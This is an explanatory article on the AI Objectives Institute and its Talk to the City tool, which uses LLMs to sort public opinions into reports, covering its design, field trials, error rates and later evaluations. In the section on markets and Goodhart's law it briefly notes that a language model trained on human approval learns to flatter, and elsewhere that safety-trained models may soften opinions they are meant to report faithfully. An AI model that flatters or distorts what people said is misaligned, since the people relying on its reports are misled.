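# Bruno Marnette, the AI Objectives Institute and the case for AI-assisted deliberation in alignment

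## Who are Bruno Marnette and the AI Objectives Institute, and what do they argue?

Talk to the City is an open-source tool that sorts many people's free-form opinions into topics and short claims, and links each claim to the words it came from. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a small American nonprofit research lab, began developing it in February 2023, and Bruno Marnette led the team behind it that year. AOI wants governments, unions and other bodies to use such tools to learn what large numbers of people want, and why. It also argues that groups with this knowledge will govern artificial intelligence better.

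The argument uses three concepts: alignment, large language models and deliberation. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it affects actually want. This is hard because engineers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. AOI also applies the term to institutions. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system ChatGPT runs on, is trained on text and can read, summarise and write language. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and may change their views, whereas a poll or a vote records only their views at one moment.

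Colleen McKenzie, who has served as AOI's executive director, explained why deliberation is worth the extra effort over voting in a Foresight Institute talk, *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*. She argued that opinions change and that votes run into the dilemmas of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. In the classic case, three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority rule picks no winner. Talking does not remove the cycle, but it can bring out the values behind each ranking, and sometimes an option that nobody had listed.

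### The institute and Marnette's part in it

Peter Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist, co-founded AOI and was its chief scientist. He had spent many years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and helped create Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for encrypting web traffic. On his homepage, he described AOI as an organisation for work on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". He died suddenly in 2022, at 43. A friend wrote in The Markup that the two of them had moved from privacy to AI over a decade.

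Deger Turan, AOI's first president and chief executive according to Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* profile, then built up the organisation. During his tenure, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on large-scale technological risk, announced a recommended grant of $500,000 to AOI in *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), for Talk to the City and a second project called Moral Mirror. Turan left to run the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2024, a date given on the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan* page. AOI received its formal nonprofit status that year, and its donation page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, still lists it as a small organisation. It was active at the start of 2026 but rarely publishes. The archive in Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter* has issues from December 2024, June 2025 and February 2026.

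Marnette's documented involvement dates from 2023, when the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* page listed him as team lead. The page introduced the tool as a proof of concept and presented early reports on AI policy and on generative AI in Taiwan. He also seems to have worked with vTaiwan, a civic project that has run public consultations on Taiwanese policy since 2014. In *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, a late-2023 transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Cui recalled a meeting that week with Turan, "Bruno" and other vTaiwan members, where they discussed consulting the public on a coming AI law and putting the results into Talk to the City. Cui suggested that Bruno, who was thought to be in London, could join the weekly meetings online. No one in the exchange used Bruno's surname, but he is very probably Marnette, given Marnette's job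 at the time.

He also took part in the Deliberative Alignment Forum, a series of roughly fortnightly discussions that ran for seven months from March 2023. Other participants included Colin Megill, a co-founder of the survey tool Polis, and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) thanked the forum but added that taking part did not imply agreement with everything in the paper, so readers cannot infer Marnette's own position from it. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a standard description of the institute's tool dated May of that year, lists seven team members but not Marnette.

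Marnette has published little under his own name, and the 2023 project page has no byline, so the case is best treated as AOI's, as the institute put it while he ran the project. Turan and McKenzie (2024) restated it in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, in places almost word for word. They kept the page's opening contrast between AI as a source of concern and a source of hope for democracy, and its phrase about a "spiral of declining trust". The continuity suggests a shared institutional view more than one person's theory.

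### What AOI is trying to do

The AI Objectives Institute set out its strategy in an undated post. It divides its work into three avenues:

- Sociotechnical alignment promotes ways of building AI that leave both the systems and the institutions around them easier to govern.
- Scalable coordination looks for ways to make cooperation and deliberation possible in large groups. Talk to the City belongs here.
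- Human autonomy covers research on protecting people's ability to think and act for themselves, including experiments that use existing AI to make society more resilient.

The three are connected by a strategy called differential technological development, which AOI borrowed largely from Sandbrink and colleagues, who had set it out in 2022. The strategy is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that defences are ready when people need them. AOI favours it because it works without an exact forecast of what AI will do, can be started at any stage, and does not require directly opposing the commercial incentives that drive the field. The institute planned to model the choice as a repeated game, in which a civilisation uses some of its capabilities each round and gains or loses autonomy for later rounds as a result. For instance, a society that can no longer tell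 true information from machine-made falsehoods is less able to decide about the next technology.

Under this strategy, AOI said it would do no research on making models more capable, and none on technical alignment or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) unless the work bore on how AI fits into social systems. So it builds on other people's models. The reports that Turan and McKenzie discuss used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Such a tool improves whenever the commercial models do, without AOI having to do that research, but it also shares any faults they have.

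Whether Talk to the City counts as protective depends on AOI's theory of impact, which has four parts. First, the institute regards a failure to deal with existential risk (the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse) as a failure of social coordination, and expects better public deliberation to reduce that risk. Second, it holds that even if technical alignment were solved, people would still have to deliberate about how to use very capable AI well. Third, it expects that governable AI will need engineering approaches that large commercial labs will not pursue, and sees a role there for a small nonprofit. Fourth, it believes that socially useful AI work done now carries over to aligning far stronger systems later.

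The case for Talk to the City rests mostly on the governance claim and on the hope that present work will carry over. AOI's post gives no data for either. AOI concedes that the link between near-term and long-term work can be "complex and unexpected", which is a fair warning about its own plan. A ministry could also use the tool's reports to find its critics, so whether the tool is protective depends on who uses it and under what rules.

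### Why markets and ministries count as alignment problems

AOI's practice of discussing AI, markets and bureaucracies together began with its founder, Eckersley. In an online exchange with sceptics of the institute, he explained that some bad market outcomes can be thought of as missing terms in an objective function, the quantity that a system works to maximise. A factory that pays nothing for polluting a river will pollute it, because clean water does not affect its profits. He proposed asking, carefully and case by case, whether and how to add the missing incentive, and denied that this meant dismantling markets.

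Adding incentives can go wrong too, and he saw this as the closest parallel to AI. Taxes, subsidies, regulations and product labels all risk running into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Schools judged by test scores start teaching to the test. A language model trained on human approval learns to flatter. Eckersley thought that people on the left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they make different guesses about whether markets or the bureaucracies trying to correct them fail more often. He wrote that AOI aimed to reduce both kinds of failure.

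The analogy helps identify problems but is much less useful for solving them, because techniques from one field will not simply carry over to the other. Nobody wrote a market's objective, and nobody can change it by editing a line of code. Many market failures happen because people acting sensibly for themselves produce results that are bad for everyone, not because a designer made a mistake. Engineers can also copy an AI system, run it a thousand times on the same situation and examine its internals, but they can't do any of this with the staff of a ministry.

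Talk to the City needs only a modest version of the idea, though. To correct a ministry or a model, people have to know what those affected want, and that information is scarce in both cases. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of alignment research, groups AOI with several researchers who treat institutions, cultures or economies as things to align. It estimates that the entire area has five to ten full-time workers.

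### The argument in five premises

The whole case rests on a value judgement that people affected by powerful systems should have a say in what those systems do. Konya and colleagues explicitly state their belief that humanity should keep and expand its power to choose its own future, and they tell readers who disagree that the paper is probably not for them. No experiment could settle whether this judgement is right, but the rest of the argument is mainly claims about the world that evidence can support or undermine.

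1. Democratic institutions are too slow for the crises they face, and they are losing trust. This is an empirical premise. AOI's project page describes a spiral in which people who lose faith in the process stop taking part and stop accepting its results, which costs the process still more trust. The page reports this as a worry that many people share and gives no figures. Surveys can measure trust and anyone can time a consultation, but the causal link is harder to pin down. If people distrust their government because of corruption or stagnant wages, quicker consultation will do little to win them back.

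2. Existing methods of asking people force a choice between scale and detail. This too is empirical, and it is the least controversial of the five. Turan and McKenzie point out that large polls ask narrow questions, often with leading wording, while focus groups draw out detailed opinions from only a few people. Referendums reach everyone but are slow, and most voters have no time to study every issue. For Turan and McKenzie the constraint is how much text a team of human analysts can process. That is surely one limit. Another is the time people have to talk with each other, and faster reading does nothing for it. AOI accepts this in its process card, where it lists the lack of back-and-forth between participants as a deliberate limitation. On the definition given earlier, Talk to the City supports deliberation without itself being a place where people deliberate.

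3. LLMs ease that trade-off. This premise is empirical and the easiest to test directly. An LLM can read thousands of comments in a fraction of the time a person would need, and the AI Objectives Institute put the usual cost of a report on about 100 paragraph-long responses at under $10. Poorer groups could then afford an analysis that used to require a paid team. An outside assessment from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls AI a "partial but meaningful solution" to the tension between scale and depth, and gives Talk to the City as one example. AOI itself treated the matter as open in 2023, when the first research question on Marnette's project page was whether LLMs were yet reliable enough to be helpful. Turan was blunter in a meeting with Taiwanese officials, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*. Showing them an experimental feature that let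 users chat with a simulated group, he said it would "probably not" represent the community accurately. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told him that without a way to find cruxes, the points that explain much of a wider disagreement, the tool would be "just a glorified focus group". And however good the model, it cannot report the views of people whom nobody asked. AOI lists a sufficiently representative sample among its assumptions.

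4. Groups that understand their members better will govern AI better. Here the argument is part empirical and part not, since "better" needs a standard and people disagree about the standard. The factual part contains several steps: leaders have to read the report, believe it, have the power to act on it, and want to. AOI words its own claim cautiously. Automated analysis cannot replace human discussion, according to the process card, but it can improve the information that groups and their leaders have when they decide. Better information is compatible with no change in the decision at all.

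5. Better-governed AI improves the tools in turn. Turan and McKenzie call the result a "virtuous circle": AI helps groups to act together, their decisions feed into AI governance and safety institutions, and AI's effect on society improves. This is an empirical forecast, and the least secure premise of the five. In the process card the tools improve because AI grows more capable, and that would happen whether or not anyone governed it well. For the circle to close, good governance must itself make the tools better. Turan and McKenzie supply one example of how governance choices reach the tools, and it cuts the other way. Developers often use human ratings to train models to give less offensive answers. A model with that training may soften or distort opinions that participants really expressed, including ugly ones, when its job is to report them faithfully. A safety measure that makes sense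 for a chatbot can thus make a public consultation less accurate, unless those who govern AI know about the conflict and ask for models that can do both.

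## How does Talk to the City turn many opinions into one report?

AOI has built Talk to the City in two ways. In 2023, when Marnette led the team, the software grouped opinions by similarity and an LLM then named the groups. In the version that Turan and McKenzie described in 2024, an LLM names the topics first and then sorts opinions under them. Both methods can lose opinions, but in different ways.

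### The 2023 design: group first, name later

Turan demonstrated the early version to Taiwanese officials in the meeting that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs transcribed. The user picked a prompt (a written instruction to the model), and an LLM extracted short arguments from the raw text. It extracted 191 from one dataset. The software then converted each argument into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words, as with "raise the minimum wage" and "pay workers more."

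Next, an algorithm looked for dense clusters of embeddings, and the user could choose one or two levels of groups. In notes on the AI Objectives Institute tool, a user called nishio identifies the method as BERTopic, which uses UMAP to reduce each embedding to fewer numbers and HDBSCAN to find the clusters. Finally, an LLM labelled each group by its theme and by what distinguished it from the others. Turan thought the labels needed to include the distinction because in a consultation on AI, every group's theme is likely to be AI.

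The weakness of this design is that an embedding captures a sentence's topic much better than its author's position. "Change the rota" and "don't change the rota" can land in the same group, under a label that mentions only rotas. HDBSCAN can also leave an isolated point, such as an unusual opinion, outside every group. However, no LLM decides which opinions belong together, so anyone with the same numbers and settings can check the grouping. The approach is still used elsewhere. For example, Scribe, a tool presented by the British research network EDICa (2025), splits up long replies, groups the parts by their embeddings and has an LLM summarise each group.

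### The later design: name first, then file

Turan and McKenzie set out four steps:

1. An LLM gets the full text of all the responses and returns a list of topics and subtopics.
2. It goes through each response, extracts claims, and files each claim, with the words behind it, under a topic and subtopic.
3. It compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those with equivalent content, keeping all the source text.
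4. The software sorts topics by number of claims, draws charts and produces a web page.

The first step needs a model that can take in a lot of text at once, and AOI credited GPT-4's larger capacity for the well-organised report it got from a set of interviews. Because the LLM works with sentences, it can tell support from opposition. But the report now depends on the first list of subjects. If the model overlooks a subject that two people out of two thousand raised, the second step has no suitable heading for their claims, which may end up under a poor one or be left out.

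The AI Objectives Institute's process card has a sample question for a labour union: "What should be our top priorities for improving workplace conditions?" The six replies below and the claims are invented. A real run might word or sort the claims differently.

| Member | Reply | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | We only see the rota two days ahead, so I can't book childcare. | The rota should come out earlier. |
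| Ben | Tell us our shifts two weeks in advance. | Workers should know their shifts two weeks ahead. |
| Chloe | No more last-minute shift changes. And the warehouse is freezing. | Managers should stop changing shifts at the last minute. The warehouse is too cold. |
| Dev | Fix the heating, put chairs in the break room and clear the fire exit. | The heating needs repair. The break room needs chairs. The fire exit needs clearing. |
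| Ella | Pay. Nothing else comes close. | Higher pay should come first. |
| Farid | Leave the rota alone. I like picking up shifts at short notice. | Short-notice shifts should stay available. |

In the first step, the LLM reads all six replies and proposes three topics: Scheduling (with the subtopics notice of shifts and choice of shifts), Building (heating, break room, fire safety) and Pay (wages). In the second, it extracts the nine claims in the right-hand column. This already involves interpretation, since the LLM turns the problem Ana described into a demand, and her childcare appears only in the quotation.

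How the third step goes depends on the prompt. Suppose it tells the LLM to merge only claims that clearly ask for the same thing. Chloe's cold warehouse and Dev's broken heating become one claim with two quotations, leaving eight. If the prompt calls for more aggressive merging, the LLM may also combine Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's claims about shifts into "Workers need more notice of their shifts", and six remain. The fourth step then sorts the topics, and the two prompts produce different winners:

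| Topic | Members who raised it | Claims, light merging | Claims, heavy merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Building | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Pay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Light merging puts Scheduling at the top of the report and heavy merging puts Building there, though nobody has changed their mind. Heavy merging also hides Ben's figure of two weeks and blurs Chloe's point, since publishing the rota early won't help her if managers keep changing it.

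The number of topics also affects the report. With light merging and a limit of two topics, the LLM might combine Scheduling and Building into "Working conditions", which would have seven claims while Pay had one. With four topics, it might split Building into Comfort and Safety, giving the blocked fire exit its own heading. The prompt writer can also suggest themes for the main topics. AOI intends the tool for leaders who want to avoid imposing a frame through narrow questions, but a leader who edits the prompt can still impose one after people have answered.

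These counts are not votes. Dev raised the count for Building by listing three things in one sentence. Farid wants the rota left alone, but his claim helps move Scheduling up the page. Pay comes last because only Ella mentioned it, but no one asked the other five about it, and they might all have put it first or taken it for granted. The report also gives the number of people who raised each topic, which corrects for Dev's list but not for the other two problems. AOI rules out using the tool for secure voting with verified identities.

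### What a link to a quotation can guarantee

A claim can link directly to its source. For the interviews AOI analysed in Michigan, one click opened the video at the moment the person was speaking. Turan and McKenzie regard these links as the main way to make an LLM's summaries transparent, and the links do protect against invented claims. If the model wrongly attributes a wish for longer hours to Ana, anyone who opens the link can see that she didn't express one.

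A link to the source quotation is less helpful when the words are real but the speaker didn't mean them. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, the project's own write-up on the experiment-logging site Weights & Biases, gives an example. The developers ran the tool on essays about AI, including one by the researcher Katja Grace, and it credited her with the claim that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment. The sentence was in her essay, but in a list of other people's opinions. A reader who followed the link would have found the quotation and probably felt reassured. Sarcasm causes the same problem, and Audrey Tang told Turan that it often shows only in a speaker's tone or face.

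Links also can't reveal an omission, since a claim that the LLM never extracted has no link. Someone has to compare the report with the replies. Turan and McKenzie suggest letting participants write a rough summary to compare with the machine's, and asking people to confirm the model's account of their views. Asking for confirmation seems the better safeguard, because Grace would have spotted the mistake at once. According to the *tttc-turbo documentation*, an offshoot of the tool called Talk to the City Turbo had a button meant to let readers flag a claim as inaccurate, miscategorised or not part of the dataset, though only the last option worked when the developers wrote the page.

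### How it differs from Polis

Polis collects votes from the start. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. Writing the report is then a fairly simple matter of counting. In the union, Ella could have submitted "Higher pay should come first" and the other five would have voted on it, providing information that Talk to the City lacks.

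Polis captures less detail in return. Turan wanted contributions longer than a tweet. He also complained that Polis results are "incredibly path dependent" because the early statements largely settle the conclusions, and he saw little new data after about twenty statements. Talk to the City can take anything from a sentence to an hour-long interview, but its participants never react to each other.

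The two tools can also be used together. In *Recursive Public*, a project by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, about a thousand people set out their priorities for AI governance through Polis, and the team also tried LLM analysis. The institute's 2023 project page links to a Talk to the City report on this data, in which readers could filter arguments by level of consensus because participants had voted. Turan was interested in having AI estimate consensus where there were no votes, but admitted that this "does compromise human input".

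Disagreement is also hard to estimate. In the crux experiment that Weights & Biases hosts, an LLM writes a statement for each subtopic that would split the speakers as evenly as possible, then assigns each speaker to a side. The software then compares the statements in pairs. A speaker adds 1 to a pair's score by accepting one statement and rejecting the other, 0.5 if either opinion is unknown, and 0 if the two opinions match. A pair can score high without the controversy that the developers take a high total to indicate. If ten people all accept the first statement and reject the second, the pair gets the maximum score even though they agree with each other completely. Choosing statements that split the group makes this less likely but doesn't fix the scoring method.

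The method also depends on the topic list. In the invented union, Farid's claim is under choice of shifts and Ben's is under notice of shifts. An LLM that looks for cruxes one subtopic at a time would never compare the two claims, so it would miss the only real dispute in the report.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The AI Objectives Institute listed separate GitHub repositories for the two designs, one for the older report pipeline, last updated in August 2024, and one for the later tool, subtitled "trying a js-only approach". A small prototype for extracting "moral graphs", last updated in April 2024, has the description "Bruno's Moral Learning Hackathon". It is one of the few public examples of what is probably Marnette's own work after 2023.

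By September 2025 the later tool had become a hosted service, according to the AI Objectives Institute's introduction to the repository. The user uploads a spreadsheet in which each row has an identifier, a participant's name and a comment. One program runs the website, a second manages the jobs, and a third sends the text to an LLM. The Carnegie Endowment still counted the tool among mass deliberation platforms in May 2026.

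Groups can also run the code themselves. According to an earlier set of instructions from the AI Objectives Institute (AOI), preserved in a copy belonging to the nonprofit GainForest, a report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes. Users can rewrite the prompts for topics, extraction and merging separately. For data from Google Sheets, they can limit each email address to one submission, a modest defence against people flooding a consultation. AOI has also worked on a WhatsApp agent that collects opinions through conversation.

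### Talking to a simulated group

The name Talk to the City was once more literal. An experimental chat feature that Turan showed in Taiwan passed all the opinions in a group to an LLM, which answered on the group's behalf. Turan valued this mainly for research, because he could question two groups to find the cruxes of their disagreement and take those to a real town hall. McKenzie saw wider uses. According to the Foresight Institute summary of her talk, the chatbots were meant to help people discuss a subject with those who held different views.

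Turan doubted the feature's accuracy, and he wanted to keep it out of the main tool in case it put off people who distrust AI. He had also noticed that users didn't know what to ask. In the Michigan project he tried the simpler approach of putting people who disagreed in touch with each other, which he called "amazing".

Before AOI published a post about the tool, Turan's colleagues persuaded him to leave out the phrase "in silico deliberation", meaning deliberation inside a computer. He said this was because the term frightens people and because many do not want AI to replace human deliberation. He did not say whether Marnette was among those who objected.

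Later evidence supports their caution. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined 1,980 runs in which five LLM agents took up a topic that a human citizens' assembly had already debated. Two-thirds of the runs included a discussion, and the rest served as a baseline. The agents were about as courteous and as good at justifying their views as people are. To test whether they also reasoned together, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how strongly two participants' ratings of the considerations correlate with how strongly their policy rankings correlate. The index is 1 − 2*g*, where *g* is the average gap between the two correlations across all pairs. For example, two people whose ratings correlate at 0.6 and whose rankings correlate at 0.5 have a gap of 0.1 and score 0.8. Participants can disagree sharply about policy and still score well if they disagree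 about the considerations to the same degree.

Human assemblies gained 0.099 on this index by deliberating. LLM groups gained about 0.029, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and their scores fell on some ethically contested topics. The agents also started out too similar. The average distance between their survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for people. During discussion, the agents' answers moved slightly further apart, while people's moved closer together.

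Flechtner tried to fix this by giving the agents different views in 60 further discussions on three topics. The method, which resembled AOI's chat feature, was to sort real citizens' answers into five groups, write a profile of each group's values, and have an agent speak for each group. The agents' starting distance rose to 27.7, well beyond the human figure, which may mean that they were exaggerating their groups' views. The index did not improve. People in the assemblies had moved closer on policies more than on considerations, but the agents moved closer on considerations and hardly at all on policies, as if they were adjusting their reasons to suit conclusions they already held.

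This was a small pilot with two models that newer ones have since replaced. AOI's feature also gave the LLM people's full statements, not a short profile, and had it talk to a human. The results are therefore a much stronger argument against letting simulated groups settle something among themselves than against using one to prepare questions for a real meeting. Researchers are still building such simulations. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, presents a system in which LLM agents play the people a policy would affect. The system reports a failure to agree as a result in its own right, which removes the pressure to manufacture a consensus. But the disagreements are still between characters played by a model, and officials would have to ask the people concerned whether they recognise those disagreements.

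## How accurate and useful were the reports in real consultations?

Marnette's team treated its first reports as experiments. On the 2023 project page, the AI Objectives Institute asked whether LLMs were already reliable enough to help, which interfaces made a large body of opinion easiest to understand, and how to limit the safety and quality problems of the models then available. The page listed a report on interviews with activists in Michigan as "coming soon".

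Turan and McKenzie gave the fullest answers in June 2024, when they described trials in Michigan, in Taiwan and at the Mina Foundation, a blockchain organisation. Marnette was not an author, so the conclusions are theirs. All three trials used GPT-4 models that are now old, so the error rates are out of date, but the kinds of mistake the models made are still worth knowing.

### Michigan: 529 claims, checked by the people who made them

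Heal Michigan was a project with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that serves formerly incarcerated people and their families. In the summer of 2023, the team recorded about eight hours of video interviews with 12 people, 10 of whom had been in prison, many for more than a decade. Each described the problems their community faced and suggested solutions. The LLM extracted 529 claims, and the participants reviewed all of them.

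They flagged 7 claims as inaccurate and 4 as filed under the wrong topic. Another 15 were removed from the report because they were duplicates or because someone asked. Together these are 26 of 529 claims, or 4.91%. The team corrected the first 11 and reported a "revised error rate" of 15 out of 529, or 2.84%. The name is misleading, because those 15 claims were no longer in the report. Some may not have been errors, since a person can regret saying something that the LLM recorded correctly. Only 11 claims, about 2%, were clearly wrong or misplaced, and the review found no invented ones.

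The share of claims flagged varied widely between participants. Six participants flagged nothing, while one flagged 5 of 37 claims, or 13.5%. Three people accounted for 19 of the 26 flags. The LLM may have handled some speakers worse than others, or some participants may have checked more carefully. With only 12 participants, replacing a few of them could have changed the average considerably.

A more serious limitation is that participants checked only what the LLM had included. The Michigan review therefore measured something close to *precision*, the share of included items that are correct, rather than *recall*, the share of all relevant items that were included. If the LLM had ignored half of what people said and summarised the rest equally well, the error rate would still have been about 5%.

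Turan and McKenzie describe one omission, the story of a woman who left prison, did everything she was supposed to do and still could not find housing. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report included her story among the quotations about housing. The report did include the general claim that people need better access to housing, but a legislator would learn far less from that than from her story.

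The report also had smaller faults. It left terms such as "good time credits" unexplained, and the AI Objectives Institute says in the process card that the LLM used words the community avoids, such as "convict".

The evidence that the reports were useful is encouraging but informal. Viewers who did not know the community told the team that the video clips helped them understand it better than transcripts did. One participant found it moving to see his own interview in the report. This feedback at least partly answers Marnette's question about interfaces, though nobody ran a controlled comparison.

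### Taiwan: new themes and a muddled claim

The Taiwan AI Assembly held five workshops in 2023, on language models, medical data, data sharing, education and web3 (internet services built on blockchains). More than 400 people took part, and the organisers collected over 2,000 opinions. They used GPT-4 to summarise and classify the discussions, and later used Talk to the City to produce an interactive report. GPT-4 could therefore have introduced mistakes before the organisers ran Talk to the City.

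The report included themes that cut across the official agenda, such as "Society and Culture" and "Individuals and Society". Turan and McKenzie expected that a human analyst would have relied more on the five workshop topics. That is plausible, but they had no human-written report for comparison. They and their Taiwanese partners interviewed several people who had used other deliberation tools, and the consensus was that this report explained context and nuance better.

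The report was also long. The LLM produced the maximum of ten subtopics for at least one topic, with separate headings for "Workshop and Discussion" and "Workshop Experience". A lower limit would have made the report easier to skim but grouped more dissimilar points together. One version already combined two different questions. One person asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and another asked whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients to hospital. The LLM turned these into a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital.

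The difference matters for policy because fewer trips for treatment would probably be good news, while fewer companions could leave patients lonely. Both quotations were real, so checking for invented statements would not have caught the error. Turan and McKenzie therefore advise users to look for conflation more than for hallucination.

### Mina: little to summarise

The Mina Foundation governs a blockchain project, and its members vote on proposals. In a prototype study, members could vote and give their reasons through a bot on the chat platform Discord. Fewer than half responded, and many of those voted without explaining why. The resulting report had clear categories but few claims, and its quotations were often too short to show a member's reasoning.

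Turan and McKenzie do not count this as a failure of the LLM, and they're right, because it can't summarise reasons that nobody gave. They suggest a conversational tool that asks follow-up questions. It might elicit more from people who reply, but would help less with the majority who didn't. The foundation's discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot check the report either.

### Is the error rate 5% or 10%?

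In their advice to other users, Turan and McKenzie list "reasonable accuracy (5% error rate)" as a strength of LLM analysis in general, but that figure comes from the 12 Michigan interviews. According to the process card, published a month earlier, up to 10% of the opinions extracted in reports by then were redundant or in the wrong topic.

The 10% figure is a maximum across several reports and leaves out inaccurate claims, whereas the 5% figure includes them. In Michigan, removals and misfilings together came to 19 claims, or 3.6%, so at least one other report probably had redundant and misfiled claims at more than twice that rate. AOI was also comparing the tool with older methods of grouping text, but the card contained no results from that comparison.

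### An analyst with no stake in the outcome

Turan and McKenzie saw an advantage, unrelated to accuracy, in using an LLM for the Mina Foundation. A member who summarises other members' opinions gains influence over the result and might use it. An LLM cannot profit from a proposal, so they call it a "relatively objective and uninvolved alternative".

This argument deals with motives, but an analyst with no stake in a decision can still describe one side badly, as Turan and McKenzie's own warning about safety training implies. They also concede that an LLM has no objective point of view. The person who chooses the model and edits the prompts may well have a stake too. None of the three trials checked whether the LLM reported offensive opinions less faithfully than polite ones.

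*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for concern about what LLMs write on their own. It compared models' comments on proposed US regulations with real public comments. Most models' comments tended to align with those from government, matching up to 68% of government commenters' claims. They matched as few as 26% of the claims from labour unions, which AOI had named as a promising next group of users. Asking the models to adopt different personas did not fix the skew.

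LLMs also tend to write less forcefully than people. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays on debates with two clear sides and found that 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, against 63.4% of the LLM essays. But an LLM summarising a union member's complaint, rather than writing its own opinion, has the complaint to work from. That should reduce the skew, though neither study tested whether it removes the skew entirely.

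### What newer tests have found

British government teams have built tools that do similar work and tested them on a much larger scale. The evidence is strongest for sorting responses under a list of themes that people have approved. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits after a tool called Consult had sorted them.

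The evaluators used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a reviewer assigns a reply to "pay" and "safety" and the tool finds only "pay", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers of the same response averaged 0.710 against each other. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

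The comparison favours Consult, though, because every reviewer started from its answers. If two reviewers each change a different 20 responses out of 100, each agrees with Consult on 80, but they agree with each other on only 60. Consult would come out ahead even if every change corrected a mistake. The changes are more informative than the comparison. Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult missed themes about three times as often as it assigned wrong ones.

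The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more helpful here because it includes blind tests, in which the human analysts never saw the AI's work. The tool runs on Google's Gemini models.

| Task | Analysts worked blind | Reviewers edited the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the main themes (recall) | 75% | 90% |
| Sorting responses under themes (F1) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

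Some of the gap probably comes from anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. The tests also used different questions, and the department upgraded its models during the live pilots, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap.

In the blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified (75%), and 57% on its worst question. About half of the tool's own themes matched none of the analysts' themes, and the department could not tell how many of these were invented and how many were real themes that the analysts had missed or thought minor. The 75% recall is also hard to call an advance, because a 2024 study co-written by some of the tool's developers found recall between 46% and 80% across 20 LLMs, though on different data.

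The improvement in practical usefulness is clearer. The tool has analysed about 200,000 responses, and the Department for Transport estimates that it saves 50–70% of the cost and time of handling a medium-sized consultation. This estimate accounts for human review of the themes, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses read. Both British teams also looked for demographic bias. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not, and the transport tool showed no systematic differences between groups.

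The choice of model still affects the report. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave 1,260 comments on a US food-assistance rule to four LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. All four distinguished support from opposition with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. But GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 themes and Mistral Medium only 137, and each model's labels overlapped far less with other models' labels than with its own under a different prompt. Some of these differences are only in wording, but a ministry that switched models could still get a differently organised report from the same comments. This matters for Talk to the City because its later version starts by asking an LLM for a list of topics.

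### Minority views

LLM summaries are still weakest at representing opinions that few people hold. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 LLMs summarise them. They trained a separate model on 3,600 human assessments to score each summary from 0 to 1, and kept another 900 to test it. The best LLM, GPT-5 Mini, averaged 0.622 and the worst 0.550. Scores stopped improving once the LLMs had about 100 opinions to summarise.

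The researchers then gathered 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. An algorithm also picked out opinions that were unusual in content, such as one from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha. Summaries represented these opinions less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04, while scores for random groups of the same size differed by 0.002 at most.

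These gaps are small, and the scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). But the pattern held for most of the models, and it matches what critics of majority-driven summaries would predict. Talk to the City may do somewhat better because its LLM extracts claims from each response in turn, whereas the LLMs in this study wrote one summary of everything. The study did not test that design, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

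The woman in Michigan shows a related difficulty, because her experience was unusual even though her need for housing was common. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), on research into how vulnerable people interact with robots, found that LLMs and human analysts disagreed systematically, especially about lived experience and social meaning. More capable models may not solve this problem if the prompt favors general themes.

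Better prompts help to some extent. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes having the LLM count how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary. This can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions, but it is less reliable with small models, which may miscount.

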